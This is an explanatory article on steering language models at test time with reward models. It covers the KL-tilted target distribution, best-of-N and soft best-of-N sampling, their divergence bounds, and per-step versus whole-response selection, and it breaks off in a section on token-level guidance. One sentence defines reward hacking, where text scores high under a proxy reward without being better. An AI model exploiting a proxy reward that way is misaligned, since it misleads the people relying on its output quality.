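# Reward-guided decoding at test time: soft best-of-N sampling and speculative decoding

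## What does it mean to steer a language model with a reward at test time?

Reward-guided decoding is a way to improve the text a language model writes without retraining the model. The model generates text, a second model scores it, and a selection rule uses the scores to choose what to keep. This happens at test time, also called inference time, when the trained model is in use. Decoding is the step that turns the model's probabilities into words. The simplest method, best-of-N, draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Generating N answers with a large model takes roughly N times the computation of generating one, so newer methods have a small, fast model draft much of the text. Nearly all of these methods have the same target distribution, which trades a higher score against closeness to the original model.

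### A language model as a distribution

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole continuation y is therefore the product of each token's probability given x and the tokens before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this product as the common basis of modern language models.

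For a fixed prompt, then, the model amounts to a probability distribution over every text that could follow. The symbol π_B(y | x) stands for that distribution in the case of the target model, the large model whose output someone wants to improve. (Several papers say "base model", hence the B.)

Suppose a target model is partway through a maths problem and has only three possible next steps, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the model continues many times, about six runs in ten go on with A.

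### Reward models and what they approximate

A reward model takes a prompt and a piece of text and returns a number, r(x, y), that is meant to be higher for better text. It is usually a language model itself, with an extra output layer that produces a score. The classic way to train one starts from human comparisons: people see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise choice, turns scores into predictions of those picks:

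P(judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices. A response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, sorts reward models by how much text they score at once. An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete response. For maths, its training labels usually record whether the final answer was right. A process reward model (PRM) scores each reasoning step, meaning a block of text within a worked solution, here usually ended by a blank line. According to *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), PRMs have improved reasoning more than outcome models, above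 all in mathematics, but outcome scoring is simpler to implement. PRMs are harder to implement because a person or an automated method has to judge every step of every solution in the training data. At test time, scoring each step lets a procedure discard a bad one before the model builds on it.

The score a PRM gives a step can mean two different things. In the traditional training setup that Lambert describes, annotators mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, whether or not the solution is heading anywhere useful. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a PRM as an estimate of the average reward the finished answer would earn if the target model continued from this point. A true but pointless line of algebra would score well in the first sense and poorly in the second. The second sense is the relevant one for steering toward a good final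 answer, and a traditionally trained PRM provides it only to the extent that correct steps and promising steps are the same.

Either way, the score only approximates the quality people care about. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, call that quality the true reward and distinguish it from the proxy reward that a trained model computes. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, call the true reward the "golden" reward and assume that their PRM approximates it. The proxy can differ from the true reward for several reasons. Lambert lists a reward model too weak to fit people's preferences and one that overfits the comparisons it was trained on. What paid annotators choose in a controlled setting also differs from what users want later. Even accurately recorded choices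 have limits, because the winner of a comparison is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Text can therefore score high without being better, which is called reward hacking.

In the running example, the reward model gives step A a score of 0.2, step B 0.5 and step C 1.0. Step C, which the target model rarely proposes, has the highest score.

### Changing the weights, or leaving them alone

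The established way to act on such scores is to change the target model's weights, the numbers that training sets. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) summarises how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this. Developers first train the model on good example answers, then train a reward model on preferences, and finally use reinforcement learning to make high-reward answers more likely. After that, the model writes better answers without the reward model, using no more computation than ordinary generation.

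RLHF requires its computation before the model is deployed. Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe takes 10 to 100 times as much computation as the last few runs. The makers of Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, extended a single reinforcement-learning run by 21 days on 224 GPUs. That run rewarded answers that a program can check, whereas RLHF rewards answers that people prefer, but the training loop is much the same. Chittepu and colleagues add that developers may have to repeat the work for each application or group of users, and again whenever safety requirements change.

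Steering at test time leaves the language model's weights frozen and uses extra computation while the model generates. Someone who wants a different notion of quality can quickly swap the reward model. *PITA* (2025), which proposes a method of this kind, notes that such methods can also steer models whose weights are inaccessible, such as commercial models that outsiders can only query.

Steering at test time takes extra computation for every answer, so a service with heavy traffic and stable requirements may well do better to retrain the model. Methods that choose among samples also depend on the target model's ability to produce good candidates, a limitation that *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) treats as fundamental. Even so, in Chittepu and colleagues' tests of helpfulness against harmlessness, best-of-N did best among the frozen-model methods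 and came close to models with fine-tuned weights, though it did not overtake them.

Aminian and colleagues observe that both routes approximate the solution of the same optimisation problem. Stating that problem requires a measure of how much a steered model differs from the original.

### KL divergence

A model steered only to maximize reward would always produce the highest-scoring text it could find. This is a poor idea when the reward model is imperfect, because the target model's own probabilities hold much information about which text is fluent and sensible. The usual remedy is to penalize the steered model for moving away from those probabilities.

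The measure for that charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

with the sum running over all outcomes y and the logarithm to base e. In words: draw an outcome from P, take the logarithm of how many times likelier P makes it than Q does, and average over many draws. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Some people call it a distance, but it depends on the order of the two distributions.

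In the example, a rule that always chose step C would have a divergence from the target model of log(1/0.1), about 2.30, because the target model gives C a probability of 0.1. A rule that always chose A would have a divergence of 0.51. If P allows an outcome that Q rules out, the divergence is infinite. A KL penalty therefore prevents a steered model from producing text that the target model could not have produced.

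### The tilted distribution

The objective puts the two considerations together. Among all distributions π over continuations, find the one that maximises

(expected reward under π) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_B)

The positive number β sets how heavily divergence counts against reward. At β = 2, one unit of divergence cancels out half a unit of reward. A larger β reduces this penalty, so reward counts for more. Notation varies, which causes confusion. Lambert and Chittepu and colleagues use β for the coefficient in front of the divergence, which is 1/β in the formula above, while *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) writes that coefficient as λ, the temperature. The soft best-of-n paper starts from a version with a hard limit, which maximizes reward while keeping the divergence below a set amount and has the same family of solutions.

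One can solve the objective exactly, and the argument is short. Multiply everything by β, which does not move the maximum, and write the divergence out as an average under π. The quantity to maximise becomes the average, over y drawn from π, of

β r(y) − log( π(y) / π_B(y) )

Since β r(y) equals log exp(β r(y)), the reward fits inside the logarithm:

− log( π(y) / [π_B(y) exp(β r(y))] )

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution over y. It is positive, but its values do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z, and divide by it. The whole objective then equals

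log Z − KL( π ‖ π_B exp(β r) / Z )

Z does not depend on π, so the only thing left to influence is the divergence, and its smallest value is zero. It reaches zero when the two distributions coincide. The unique best choice is therefore

π_β(y | x) = π_B(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The tilted distribution is the target model's distribution with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as an instance of Bayes' rule, with the target model as the prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence. Golowich and colleagues use a variant that multiplies by the reward directly. For a maths problem, they set the reward to 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, so the tilted distribution is what the target model would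 write only when it gets the answer right.

For the three steps, with β = 2, the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Next step | Target probability | Reward r | exp(2r) | Probability × exp(2r) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.492 | 0.895 | 0.365 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.333 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.302 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | | Z = 2.449 | 1.000 |

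Step C's probability has tripled, yet A is still the most likely choice despite having the lowest reward, because its probability under the target model was so high. The expected reward rises from 0.37 under the target model to 0.54. The divergence is 0.19, which gives a penalty of 0.09 at this exchange rate, so the objective is 0.45. The unchanged target model would score 0.37. Always choosing C would give the full reward of 1.0 but a penalty of 1.15, for a total of −0.15.

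Adding the same constant to all three rewards would not change the last column, because the extra factor cancels with Z. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward model. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches the target model, and as β grows, it concentrates on the step with the highest reward. At β = 10, step C has probability 0.98.

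The tilted distribution is provably best only by the reward in the formula, which is a proxy for the true reward. Suppose the reward model scores A and B accurately but is wrong about step C, whose true reward is 0. The average true reward then falls from 0.27 under the target model to 0.24 under the tilted distribution.

### Why nobody can draw from it directly

With three outcomes, Z is a sum of three terms. For real text, it is a sum over every possible continuation. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) points out that the number of terms in sums of this kind grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token steps, and each would need a probability from the target model and a score from the reward model.

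One might hope to avoid the sum by generating the tilted text one token at a time, the way a language model normally writes. But the correct probability of the next token under the tilted distribution is

(target model's probability of the token) × V(text so far plus the token) / V(text so far)

where V of a piece of text is the average of exp(β r) over all the ways in which the target model might finish it. Whether to favour a word now depends on the rewards of texts that do not exist yet. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) calls such a distribution non-causal for this reason. The difficulty is general: *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) traces it to the product form of a language model, which makes left-to-right sampling easy and leaves most other conditional questions intractable. For a single token there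 is no future to average over, and the tilt is a matter of scoring each entry in the vocabulary. Geuter and colleagues describe sampling as intractable for anything longer.

Their statement holds for direct sampling, but the tilted distribution can also be sampled indirectly, because it is easy to draw a complete candidate from the target model and score it. If rewards cannot exceed 1, a program can keep each candidate with probability exp(β (r − 1)) and otherwise discard it and draw again. The first candidate it keeps follows the tilted distribution exactly. In the example at β = 2, it would keep about one candidate in three. However, the number of draws needed is not known in advance. At β = 10, with a target model that almost never earns any reward, the average could approach 22,000 draws for one step. Practical methods therefore fix the number of candidates beforehand and accept an approximation.

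## How do best-of-N and soft best-of-N choose an output?

Both best-of-N and soft best-of-N draw N candidates independently from the target model and score each one with the reward model. A candidate can be a whole response or a single reasoning step. Best-of-N then keeps the highest-scoring candidate, while soft best-of-N picks one at random, favouring higher scores. Only soft best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution as N grows.

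### Best-of-N

Best-of-N is the older method, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) cites work from 2020 and 2021 as early influential uses. In the running example, steps A, B and C have target probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. With N = 2, best-of-N outputs C if either draw is C, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. It outputs A only if both draws are A, which happens with probability 0.6² = 0.36. It outputs B with the remaining probability of 0.45.

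Real text has a vast number of possible continuations, each with a tiny probability, and this makes the general formula simpler than the example. Let Q(r) be the probability that a single output of the target model scores r or less. A candidate y wins when the other N − 1 candidates all score below it, which has probability Q(r(x, y))^(N−1). Any of the N positions could hold y, so the density of the output is

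N × Q(r(x, y))^(N−1) × π_B(y | x)

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) give this density in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, assuming for simplicity that no two texts have the same reward and that no single text has a noticeable share of the probability. At N = 4, best-of-N makes an output at the median of the target model's rewards half as likely (4 × 0.5³) and an output at the top four times as likely.

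Two useful quantities follow from the density. Replace each output by its percentile u = Q(r(x, y)), a number between 0 and 1. For the target model, u is spread evenly over that range. For best-of-N, u has density N u^(N−1), and under that density the average of log u is −1/N. The KL divergence of best-of-N from the target model is therefore

average of log(N u^(N−1)) = log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

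The win rate is the probability that a best-of-N output scores higher than one fresh output from the target model. It equals the average of u, which is N/(N + 1).

| N | Win rate against the target model | KL divergence from the target model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 |

These numbers are the same for every prompt, target model and reward model that meet the assumptions. Going from 4 candidates to 16 quadruples the compute and raises the win rate by 14 percentage points, while the divergence almost triples. The only way to adjust the trade-off between win rate and divergence is to change N, which must be a whole number and also determines the compute.

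When the assumptions fail, the divergence is smaller. Verdun, Oesterling, Lakkaraju and Calmon, who introduced soft best-of-N in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, note that several earlier papers took log N − (N − 1)/N as the exact value. They credit *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) with proving that it is only an upper bound. In the three-step example at N = 2, the true divergence is 0.12 and the bound is 0.19. Gui and colleagues argue that the true value nearly reaches the bound because language models have many possible responses, each very improbable. Their argument suits long responses better than short reasoning steps, where a model may put most of its probability on one wording.

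### Why two analyses of best-of-N disagree

Gui and colleagues conclude that best-of-N is "essentially optimal". They look for the distribution with the highest win rate at each level of KL divergence. Since the win rate is the average percentile, this is the same problem that produced the tilted distribution, with the percentile u in place of the reward. The solution is the target model's distribution tilted by exp(c u), where the constant c sets the allowed divergence.

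Best-of-N comes close to that solution. At N = 2 it wins 66.7% of comparisons, while the best distribution with the same divergence wins 67.6%. At N = 4 the figures are 80.0% and 80.4%, and the gap keeps shrinking as N grows. The two are close because u^(N−1) equals exp((N − 1) log u), which makes best-of-N a tilted distribution with log u as its reward. Near the top of the ranking, where best-of-N puts most of its probability, log u is almost the same as u − 1, so tilting by either gives nearly the same distribution.

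Verdun and colleagues reach a result less favourable to best-of-N. They plot the average reward itself against KL divergence for a model with only three possible outputs, which have probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The tilted distributions for all values of β trace out the Pareto frontier, the highest average reward possible at each divergence. Best-of-N lies clearly below this frontier until N reaches about 50. Soft best-of-N stays close to it, provided that β is not too large for the number of candidates.

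At N = 2, best-of-N earns an average reward of 0.145, whereas the tilted distribution with the same divergence earns 0.174. Best-of-N earns less because it makes the middle output 1.7 times as likely, although that output's reward is barely better than the worst one's, and makes the top output, whose reward is much higher, only 1.95 times as likely. The tilted distribution leaves the middle output's probability almost unchanged and makes the top output about three times as likely.

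The two analyses are compatible because they measure different things. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it does well when the goal depends only on order, as the win rate does, and worse when the size of the differences matters. It would make the same choices even if the rewards of B and C were nearly equal, as long as their order stayed the same.

The disagreement is therefore about whether the size of the difference between scores is meaningful. Gui and colleagues argue that it usually is not, because developers learn rewards from preference judgements, and any order-preserving transformation of the rewards would fit those judgements equally well. This is true if judges always prefer the better answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, however, a larger difference in score means that judges agree more often, so the size of the difference can be learned from the data. The size matters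 even more clearly for a process reward model that estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer, since a step scored 0.9 is much more useful than one scored 0.5. For such a model, average reward is the natural quantity to maximise.

Gui and colleagues also give a practical reason to prefer best-of-N, which is that it does not require an estimate of the KL divergence. Training methods with an explicit KL penalty must estimate the divergence from limited samples, and an optimiser can exploit errors in the estimate. In their experiments, the measured divergence was also a poor guide to changes readers would notice, such as response length. On single-turn dialogues from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, best-of-N with N = 8 achieved a high win rate and left the average response length nearly unchanged.

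Making N random can bring best-of-N closer to the tilted distribution. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* describes Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution and keeps the best one. The output closely approximates the tilted distribution if rewards are uniformly distributed. In that case, a reward and its percentile differ only by a shift and a scale, so percentiles preserve the relative differences between rewards.

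### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N keeps N fixed and changes the choice. After the reward model has scored the candidates y₁ to y_N, the program picks candidate i with probability

exp(β r(x, y_i)) / [exp(β r(x, y₁)) + … + exp(β r(x, y_N))]

This formula is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into probabilities. It uses only the N scores. It doesn't need the target model's probability for each candidate, because outputs the model is more likely to produce are already drawn more often.

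Suppose N = 2, β = 2, and the draws are B and C. Their weights are exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(2) = 7.39, so the program picks C with probability 7.39/10.11 = 0.73. If the draws are A and C, it picks C with probability 0.83. Summing these probabilities over all possible pairs, weighted by how likely each pair is, gives the distribution of the output.

| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence from the target model |
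|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.370 | 0 |
| Best-of-N, N = 2 | 0.360 | 0.450 | 0.190 | 0.487 | 0.121 |
| Soft best-of-N, N = 2, β = 2 | 0.508 | 0.339 | 0.154 | 0.425 | 0.022 |
| Tilted distribution, β = 2 | 0.365 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.541 | 0.187 |

With only two candidates at β = 2, soft best-of-N falls well short of the tilted distribution it approximates. Step C has a probability of 0.154 instead of 0.302, mainly because 81% of the pairs don't contain C. The result is still efficient, because a tilted distribution with β of about 0.77 has the same divergence from the target model and the same average reward to three decimal places. Best-of-N moves further from the target model and is less efficient. Its average reward is 0.487, compared with 0.505 for the tilted distribution with the same divergence.

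With N fixed, β controls how strongly soft best-of-N favors high-scoring candidates. As β approaches zero, all N candidates become equally likely to be chosen, so the output is an ordinary sample from the target model. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the highest-scoring candidate approaches one, and the method becomes best-of-N. A developer can therefore choose any amount of steering in between without generating more candidates. As N grows with β fixed, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution for that β, as long as the sum Z is finite.

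Soft best-of-N is a form of importance resampling, which statisticians used long before language models. Importance resampling produces approximate samples from a desired distribution that is hard to sample, using draws from an easier one called the proposal. The program weights each draw by its probability under the desired distribution divided by its probability under the proposal, then picks one draw in proportion to the weights. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, and Rowan and Khisti (2026), in *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference*, both describe soft best-of-N this way. Here the desired distribution is the tilted one and the proposal is the target model, so each weight is exp(β r)/Z. Z is an intractable sum, but the program never has to compute it because it is the same for every candidate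 and cancels.

### Why the output approaches the tilted distribution

Verdun and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between soft best-of-N and the tilted distribution. The proof mainly uses symmetry and two applications of one standard inequality. Let w(y) = exp(β r(x, y)), so that Z is the average of w over the target model's outputs, and let P_N be the distribution of the soft best-of-N output.

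Start with the probability that the output is a particular text y. This happens when one of the N positions holds y and the program picks that position. Since the positions are interchangeable, the probability is N times that of the event for position 1. Position 1 holds y with probability π_B(y). The program then picks it with probability w(y) divided by the sum of all the weights, and the other weights w₂ to w_N are random. Therefore

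P_N(y) = N π_B(y) × average of [ w(y) / (w(y) + w₂ + … + w_N) ]

Moving N inside the fraction gives

P_N(y) = π_B(y) w(y) × average of [ 1/W ], where W = (w(y) + w₂ + … + w_N)/N

This expression is exact. It differs from the tilted distribution, π_B(y) w(y)/Z, only in using W, the average weight of N candidates, instead of Z, the average weight under the target model.

The next step removes the random quantity from the denominator. Jensen's inequality for the function 1/W, which curves upward, says that the average of 1/W is at least 1 divided by the average of W. Each of the N − 1 other weights has average Z, so

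P_N(y) ≥ π_B(y) w(y) / [ w(y)/N + (N − 1)Z/N ]

This is the paper's Lemma 1. Let v(y) = w(y)/Z, the weight relative to the average. Dividing the tilted probability by the bound in the lemma gives

π_β(y) / P_N(y) ≤ 1 + (v(y) − 1)/N

The KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the soft best-of-N output is the average of the logarithm of the left-hand side, with y drawn from the tilted distribution. The logarithm curves downward, so Jensen's inequality now says that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

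KL(π_β ‖ P_N) ≤ log( 1 + (average of v under π_β − 1)/N )

One quantity remains. Under the tilted distribution each output is v(y) times as likely as under the target model, so the average of v under the tilted distribution equals the average of v² under the target model. Since v has average 1 under the target model, the average of v² is 1 plus the variance of v. That variance is the square of the coefficient of variation (CV) of the weights, meaning their standard deviation divided by their mean. The result is Theorem 1:

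KL(π_β ‖ P_N) ≤ log( 1 + CV²/N )

The bound is small when the weights are similar and large when a few rare outputs carry most of the total weight. An appendix to *Sequential Monte Carlo as Approximate Sampling* (2015) has a bound of the same form for importance samplers in general, so the soft best-of-N paper applied a known kind of result to language models.

For the three steps at β = 2, the relative weights are 0.61, 1.11 and 3.02, and CV² is 0.502. With two candidates, the bound is log(1.251), or 0.22, while the true divergence is 0.08. The next table gives both values for more candidates and adds the same divergence for best-of-N.

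| N | Upper bound for soft best-of-N | True value for soft best-of-N | True value for best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.187 | 0.187 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.078 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.026 | 0.187 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 2.51 |

At N = 2, best-of-N happens to be closer to the tilted distribution than soft best-of-N is. As N rises further, best-of-N moves past the tilted distribution toward always choosing C, and the divergence grows. Rowan and Khisti note more generally that best-of-N has no guarantee of this type. The bound of log N − (N − 1)/N limits how far best-of-N moves from the target model, not how far it is from the tilted distribution.

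### How fast the gap closes

Theorem 1 implies that the divergence shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. Verdun and colleagues also claim that it cannot shrink any faster, but both of their arguments for this contain errors.

Their Theorem 2 states that the total variation distance between the tilted distribution and soft best-of-N is at least a constant divided by √(N − 1). Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least twice the square of this distance, so the theorem would give a lower limit of order 1/N on the divergence. But the proof concludes that soft best-of-N makes every possible output less likely than the tilted distribution does, by a margin of order 1/√N, which is impossible because the probabilities in each distribution add up to 1.

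The correct rate was already known in statistics. Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues studied the same procedure, under the name sampling-importance-resampling, in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (2024). They prove that, under mild conditions on the weights, the total variation distance is of order 1/N. This implies that the KL divergence is of order 1/N² when the number of possible outputs is finite.

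The second argument is an example with two outputs, for which the authors calculate a divergence of CV²/N plus smaller terms. Their calculation leaves out the random variation in W. To first order, the ratio of the soft best-of-N probability to the tilted probability is

1 + (1 + CV² − v(y))/N

and the authors' version lacks the CV². The omission matters because the average of v under the tilted distribution is exactly 1 + CV². With the missing term restored, the contributions of order 1/N cancel and only those of order 1/N² remain. For two equally likely outputs with rewards 0 and 1, β = 1 and N = 100, the authors' formula gives a divergence of 0.0021. The true value is about 0.000008.

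Theorem 1 still holds because its proof does not rely on either argument. Its upper bound is valid but becomes looser as N grows, and most of the slack comes from the first use of Jensen's inequality. In the example at N = 2, Lemma 1 gives lower bounds of 0.454, 0.316 and 0.150 for A, B and C, which add up to 0.92 and leave 8% of the probability unaccounted for. The correction is good news for someone choosing N, because once N is fairly large, doubling it cuts the divergence to about a quarter, rather than to half as the paper's claim implies.

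The average reward also converges to that of the tilted distribution as N grows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible relative weight is exp(β)/Z, which the paper writes as M + 1. By Lemma 1, soft best-of-N then gives every output at least N/(N + M) times its tilted probability. Since no reward is negative, the average reward is also at least N/(N + M) times that of the tilted distribution. The relative shortfall is therefore at most M/(M + N), which is Theorem 3.

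In the example, M is 2.02. With two candidates, the theorem allows a shortfall of up to 50%, and the actual shortfall is 22%. With 16 candidates, it allows up to 11%, and the actual shortfall is about 4%. The guarantee requires the reward to have a known range. Process reward models that output probabilities have one, but many reward models trained on human preferences don't.

### How many candidates a given β needs

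The coefficient of variation depends on the prompt, and nobody knows it beforehand. Verdun and colleagues therefore derive a version of Theorem 1 that holds for any target model and any reward between 0 and 1. With such rewards, the weights lie between 1 and exp(β). A standard inequality limits the variance of a quantity with a known range and mean, and choosing the worst possible mean gives

KL(π_β ‖ P_N) ≤ (1/N) × sinh²(β/2)

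where sinh(t) = (e^t − e^(−t))/2. The right-hand side grows roughly like e^β/(4N) once β is more than a few units. Turning the formula around produces their Corollary 1: the divergence is at most ε whenever

β ≤ log(1 + 4Nε)

For 16 candidates and an error of 0.1, this covers β up to log(7.4), or about 2. The limit grows with the logarithm of N, so each additional unit of β requires almost three times as many candidates.

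Taken literally, the corollary would rule out much of what people do in practice. Rowan and Khisti use β = 20 in their experiments, following Geuter and colleagues. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 at that β would take about 1.2 billion candidates per step. The number is so large because the corollary covers the worst case, in which the best output has a probability of about e^(−β). At β = 20 that is roughly one in 485 million, so a sampler with far fewer candidates would almost never find it.

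A less extreme model needs far fewer candidates. In the three-step example at β = 20, the tilted distribution puts almost all its probability on C, and the target model proposes C once in ten draws. CV² is then about 9, compared with 121 million in the worst-case formula. With 16 candidates, Theorem 1 bounds the divergence at 0.45. The true value is 0.20, which corresponds to an 81% chance that at least one candidate is C.

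How rare the favoured outputs are thus matters more than β itself. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) shows that importance sampling generally needs about exp(D) draws, where D is the KL divergence of the desired distribution from the proposal, and that roughly this many are enough. How accurate this estimate is depends on how widely the logarithm of the weights varies. In the example, D approaches log 10 at large β, so the rule gives about ten candidates. If the target model proposed C once in 10,000 draws, the rule would give about 10,000. Verdun and colleagues likewise state that, for very large β, N must exceed 1 divided by the probability of the best output. Favoured outputs are even rarer among long texts, and in their simplified model of long sequences the required N grows exponentially with length.

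The paper illustrates these results numerically only in the case with three outputs and leaves tests on real generative models to future work. Its theorems hold for any target model, but they do not give the distribution of rewards that a particular model produces on a particular kind of prompt. That distribution determines whether 4 or 16 candidates are enough to get close to the tilted distribution.

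### How far soft best-of-N moves from the target model

Choosing too few candidates has a limited downside. Phan and colleagues prove that, for every N, the KL divergence of soft best-of-N from the target model is no larger than that of the tilted distribution with the same β. It is usually smaller. In the three-step example, the divergence is 0.022 with two candidates, and the limit is 0.187.

The proof compares how much each method multiplies an output's original probability. The tilted distribution multiplies it by v(y). Soft best-of-N multiplies it by a factor between v(y) and a constant c, so high-reward outputs are less likely and low-reward outputs more likely than under the tilted distribution. Both sets of factors average 1 under the target model. Pulling all the factors toward a common value while keeping their average can only reduce the divergence. The theorem does not require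 a known reward range.

The limit is of little direct use to a developer, since calculating the tilted distribution's divergence requires Z. Phan and colleagues therefore give a second limit that uses only the selection probabilities λ₁ to λ_N that the program has already computed. For one set of candidates, calculate

log N + λ₁ log λ₁ + … + λ_N log λ_N

The result is zero when all candidates are equally likely to be chosen and log N when one candidate is certain to be chosen. Its average over many sets of candidates is always at least the true divergence of soft best-of-N from the target model. This average can exceed the tilted distribution's divergence by at most log 2, or about 0.69, and an extensive numerical search suggests that the excess never goes much beyond 0.15. In the three-step example at N = 2, the average is 0.051 and the true divergence is 0.022. An earlier limit by Aminian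 and colleagues, which depends only on N, β and the range of the rewards, gives 0.57 for the same case.

One test of the estimate used a model with eight possible outputs, few enough to calculate every true value. It kept the target model fixed and moved the high rewards from common outputs to rare ones. The divergence rose sharply and the estimate followed it closely, while the limit that depends only on the range of the rewards stayed the same. In a separate test with 1,000 possible outputs, averaging over 16 sets of candidates was enough for a reliable upper limit, and 64 sets gave nearly the exact average. Developers can run this check on sample prompts before deployment to see how much change a particular combination of N and β produces.

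## Should the reward be applied to tokens, steps or whole responses?

Best-of-N and soft best-of-N can choose between pieces of text of any length, so a developer has to decide how much text to generate before each choice. Choosing between whole responses takes a very large number of candidates when responses are long. Choosing token by token takes few candidates but many reward evaluations, and it depends on scores for unfinished text, which are less reliable. For reasoning problems, the usual compromise is to choose once per reasoning step, using scores from a process reward model (PRM).

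### How many candidates a long block needs

Verdun and colleagues analyse the effect of length in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* with a simplified model. A response is a sequence of m symbols, which stand for tokens. Each symbol is drawn independently from the same distribution and has a reward between 0 and 1. The response's reward is the average of its symbols' rewards.

Suppose half of all symbols have reward 1 and the other half have reward 0, so that an average response scores 0.5, and we want a response of 500 symbols that scores 0.6. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on deviations from the mean, a response of m symbols beats the mean by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2mε²). Best-of-N over whole responses therefore needs at least about exp(2mε²) candidates, which is e¹⁰, or roughly 22,000, for m = 500 and ε = 0.1. The exact probability for these symbols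 is about 1 in 220,000, so the number needed is really about ten times larger.

Choosing each symbol separately requires generating far fewer symbols. With two candidates per symbol, at least one has reward 1 with probability 0.75, so the response scores about 0.75 on average. This takes 1,000 generated symbols, instead of at least 11 million with whole-response selection. The difference arises because symbol-by-symbol selection can combine good symbols from different candidates, so they don't all have to occur by chance in the same sequence.

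The difference comes entirely from sampling. If one could calculate the tilted distribution directly, block length would not matter in this model, because the factor exp(β × reward) splits into one factor per symbol, and tilting the whole response with β is identical to tilting each symbol with β/m. Either way, a gain of 0.1 over 500 symbols requires a KL divergence of about 10 from the target model. Importance sampling needs roughly exp(divergence) draws, so sampling whole responses takes about e¹⁰ draws, while sampling one symbol at a time involves a divergence of only 0.02 per step.

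Soft best-of-N has the same problem. Let a be 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of one symbol's weight. For a block of m symbols, the divergence of the tilted distribution from the soft best-of-N output is at most

log( 1 + (a^m − 1)/N )

The published theorem has (a − 1)^m where it should have a^m − 1. With the published expression, long blocks would need fewer candidates than short ones whenever a is below 2, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. The preceding line of the proof has the correct expression. Suppose each step in a block is drawn independently from steps A, B and C of the running example and tilted with β = 2, which gives a = 1.502. Keeping the bound at 0.1 then takes 5 candidates for a block of one step, about 550 for ten steps and about 32,500 for twenty. These numbers are enough to guarantee the bound, but fewer may also work. The exp(divergence) rule gives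 an estimate of only about 42 candidates for twenty steps, but 11,000 for fifty.

Real text violates both assumptions, as Verdun and colleagues acknowledge. Each token depends on the ones before it, and the quality of a proof is not the average quality of its words, since one wrong sign can make the proof invalid. The model explains why long blocks take a lot of compute, but developers can't use it to work out how many candidates a real maths problem needs. It also leaves out the extra compute that short blocks require, because the reward model has to run at every choice.

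### Guiding every token

At the fine end of the scale, a program adjusts the choice of every token. It gives each possible next token the score

log π_B(token | text so far) + w × r(text so far plus the token)

and then takes the highest score or samples from the softmax of the scores. As Chittepu and colleagues point out, sampling this way gives each token a probability proportional to its target probability times exp(w r). The weight w plays the part of β, and the rule tilts a single token.

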